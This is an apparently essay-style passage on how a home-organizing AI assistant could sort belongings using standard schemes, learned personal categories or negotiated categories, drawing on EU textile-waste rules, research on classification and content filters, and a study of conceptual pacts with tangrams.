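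The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2025/1892* (2025) goes further for used clothes. If Ruth drops a good winter coat into a collection container, hoping that somebody will wear it, the coat is waste as soon as it is collected. If she hands it directly to a charity with the same hope, and a professional there checks it and finds it fit to wear again, it isn't waste. The directive treats the two cases differently because nobody has yet assessed the clothes in the container, so they could be either reusable or waste.

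These rules suggest that a standard scheme is most useful when the people sorting an item can't ask its owner about it. Ruth's assistant can ask her about the coat while it is in her closet, but once it is in a container with thousands of others, the people who sort it need a category that doesn't depend on her answer.

### What a standard scheme leaves out

In their 1999 book *Sorting Things Out*, the sociologists Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star studied classification systems, from lists of diseases to apartheid's racial categories, and argued that every category gives weight to one point of view and silences another. People also tend to stop noticing a scheme once it becomes routine, and whatever doesn't fit ends up under "other". A household scheme might have entries for "working", "broken" and "duplicate". An assistant using it would file the watch under "broken", and because there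 was nowhere to record that it was a father's watch, nobody could later discover the mistake from the records.

In the interviews by Jhaver and colleagues, an Australian said that a word many social media filters would block is usually harmless where he lives. Another participant worried that a filter for body shaming would hide posts by fat people writing proudly about themselves. Friends in a minority group may use an insult for one another that would be abusive from an outsider. In each case, whether the words are harmful depends on who is speaking to whom, which the filter ignores.

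Users may not change settings they dislike, though developers might expect them to. Wang and colleagues, who compared labels, rules and prompts for filtering comments, cite research suggesting that internet users often stay with the default even when they see the benefits of changing it. They didn't measure this themselves, and they were interested in social media, where most people go to relax.

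Users may keep a default they disagree with, so acceptance can be misleading. Suppose 60 percent of users agree with a default and 40 percent don't, but only a quarter of those who disagree change it. Then 90 percent of users keep the default, and a third of them disagree with it. A developer who looked only at the settings would overestimate how many users agree.

An assistant that learns can make the same mistake if it treats every uncorrected decision as approval. If Daniel leaves a mug where the assistant put it, he may just not want to bother moving it. Users may also not realize that their categories are unusual, since people tend to overestimate how many others share them.

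People can also stay silent for a different reason. Many interview participants were reluctant to filter their feeds because they worried about missing something important, so leaving the filter off would be weak evidence of whether they accepted its definition of "toxic".

### Negotiated categories

Ruth and her assistant could also agree on a category. Two people who need to talk about something unfamiliar often settle on a name for it. In 1996, the psychologists Susan Brennan and Herbert Clark called this a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement about how to think of a thing as well as what to call it. People often keep using the name when they no longer need to be so specific, but they may drop it with a new partner or when the goal changes.

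A pact would be of limited use to an assistant if it covered only the objects that the assistant and the person had discussed. In *Ad hoc conventions generalize to new referents*, Ji, Bergey and colleagues (2025) tested whether pacts extend further, using tangrams (abstract figures made of simple geometric shapes). Each of 302 people first described 20 tangrams alone. They then played a game in pairs with ten new tangrams, in which one partner described a figure and the other had to pick it out. The pairs did this five times for each of five figures and once for each of the other five. Finally, the partners described the original 20 again for each other, without feedback.

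Every figure in the game looked somewhat like two of the original 20. After the game, partners' descriptions of the figures they hadn't discussed were more alike than before, which shouldn't happen if "happy dog" were only a name for one figure. The more one of these figures looked like a figure from the game, the more its description resembled the one used in the game.

Similarity between the partners' descriptions rose only slightly, by about 0.03 on a scale where 1 means the same meaning. How much repeated discussion mattered is unclear. The plausible range for the extra gain from discussing a figure five times instead of once included zero, although a second analysis favored such a gain by about 15 to 1. Part of the overall rise could therefore come from general practice at describing tangrams. However, after the game, partners agreed more about a new figure the more it resembled one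 they had discussed, which practice would explain less easily.

Ruth's keepsakes don't look alike, so a pact about them would have to extend to new objects on some other basis, such as who owned them. She and the assistant could start with the category she had no word for in the week of the move: the things to leave out until the van has gone. The assistant might suggest calling them "van things", give the cable and the chipped mug as examples, and ask whether the kettle is one too. If Ruth says, "Yes, and the toilet paper", the assistant has learned about the goal as well as the two objects. They can drop the term once the van has gone.

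The interviews by Jhaver and colleagues suggest that people would find the examples helpful. Seeing comments that each slider setting would remove helped participants understand the setting and judge whether it matched what they wanted. Some also asked to correct the system through examples. But making corrections takes effort too, and one participant became more irritated by unwanted posts the more time she had spent adjusting her feed.

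Ruth and Daniel could agree on a category for their shared house called "ask-first things", meaning anything that either of them might miss. Neither would have to accept that the other's keepsakes are worth keeping. The assistant would leave the watch alone because Ruth might miss it, and the cable because Daniel might. Ruth and Daniel would still need to decide where to put these things.

An assistant that suggests the names and examples also has some influence over the result. If people partly construct their preferences as they answer, calling a category "clutter" could lead Ruth to a different decision about the stub than calling it "things from that summer". It would be safer for her to choose the name, or at least to see examples of what belongs in the category and what doesn't.

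### When to use each approach

A standard scheme is the best choice when strangers have to act on a category and can't ask the owner, or when a mistake could hurt someone else. It works best for categories that depend on properties anyone can check, such as glass or hazardous chemicals. It is a poor choice for "keepsake", even if each person can adjust the cutoff, because people also differ in the criteria they use.

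A default that evidence can override suits new users, and jobs where most people agree or mistakes are easy to undo. Whether the assistant should also learn a person's own categories depends on how many objects it will sort and how much harm its mistakes do. Suppose each question counts as 0.5 on the scale where keeping a piece of trash counts as 1 and losing a keepsake counts as 100. Suppose also that the assistant needs 20 questions to learn someone's categories, and that this halves its mistakes from 30 to 15 percent. The questions are then worth asking after about 67 objects if each mistake only leaves a piece of trash in the house, but after just one object if each mistake destroys a keepsake.

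Learned categories are most valuable when people sort often, when the things they sort can't be replaced, and when users have different criteria. The assistant also needs evidence of what the person wants, and a lack of complaints isn't enough. Negotiation takes more of the user's attention, so it makes most sense when several people must share a category or when a new goal has created an unnamed one.

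One object may need more than one kind of category. If Ruth finds an old phone in a drawer, only she can say whether it is trash, because it might have been her mother's. If she shares the house, an "ask-first" label keeps it from being thrown out before she gets home. Once she decides to throw it out, the local rules for electrical waste determine where it goes.
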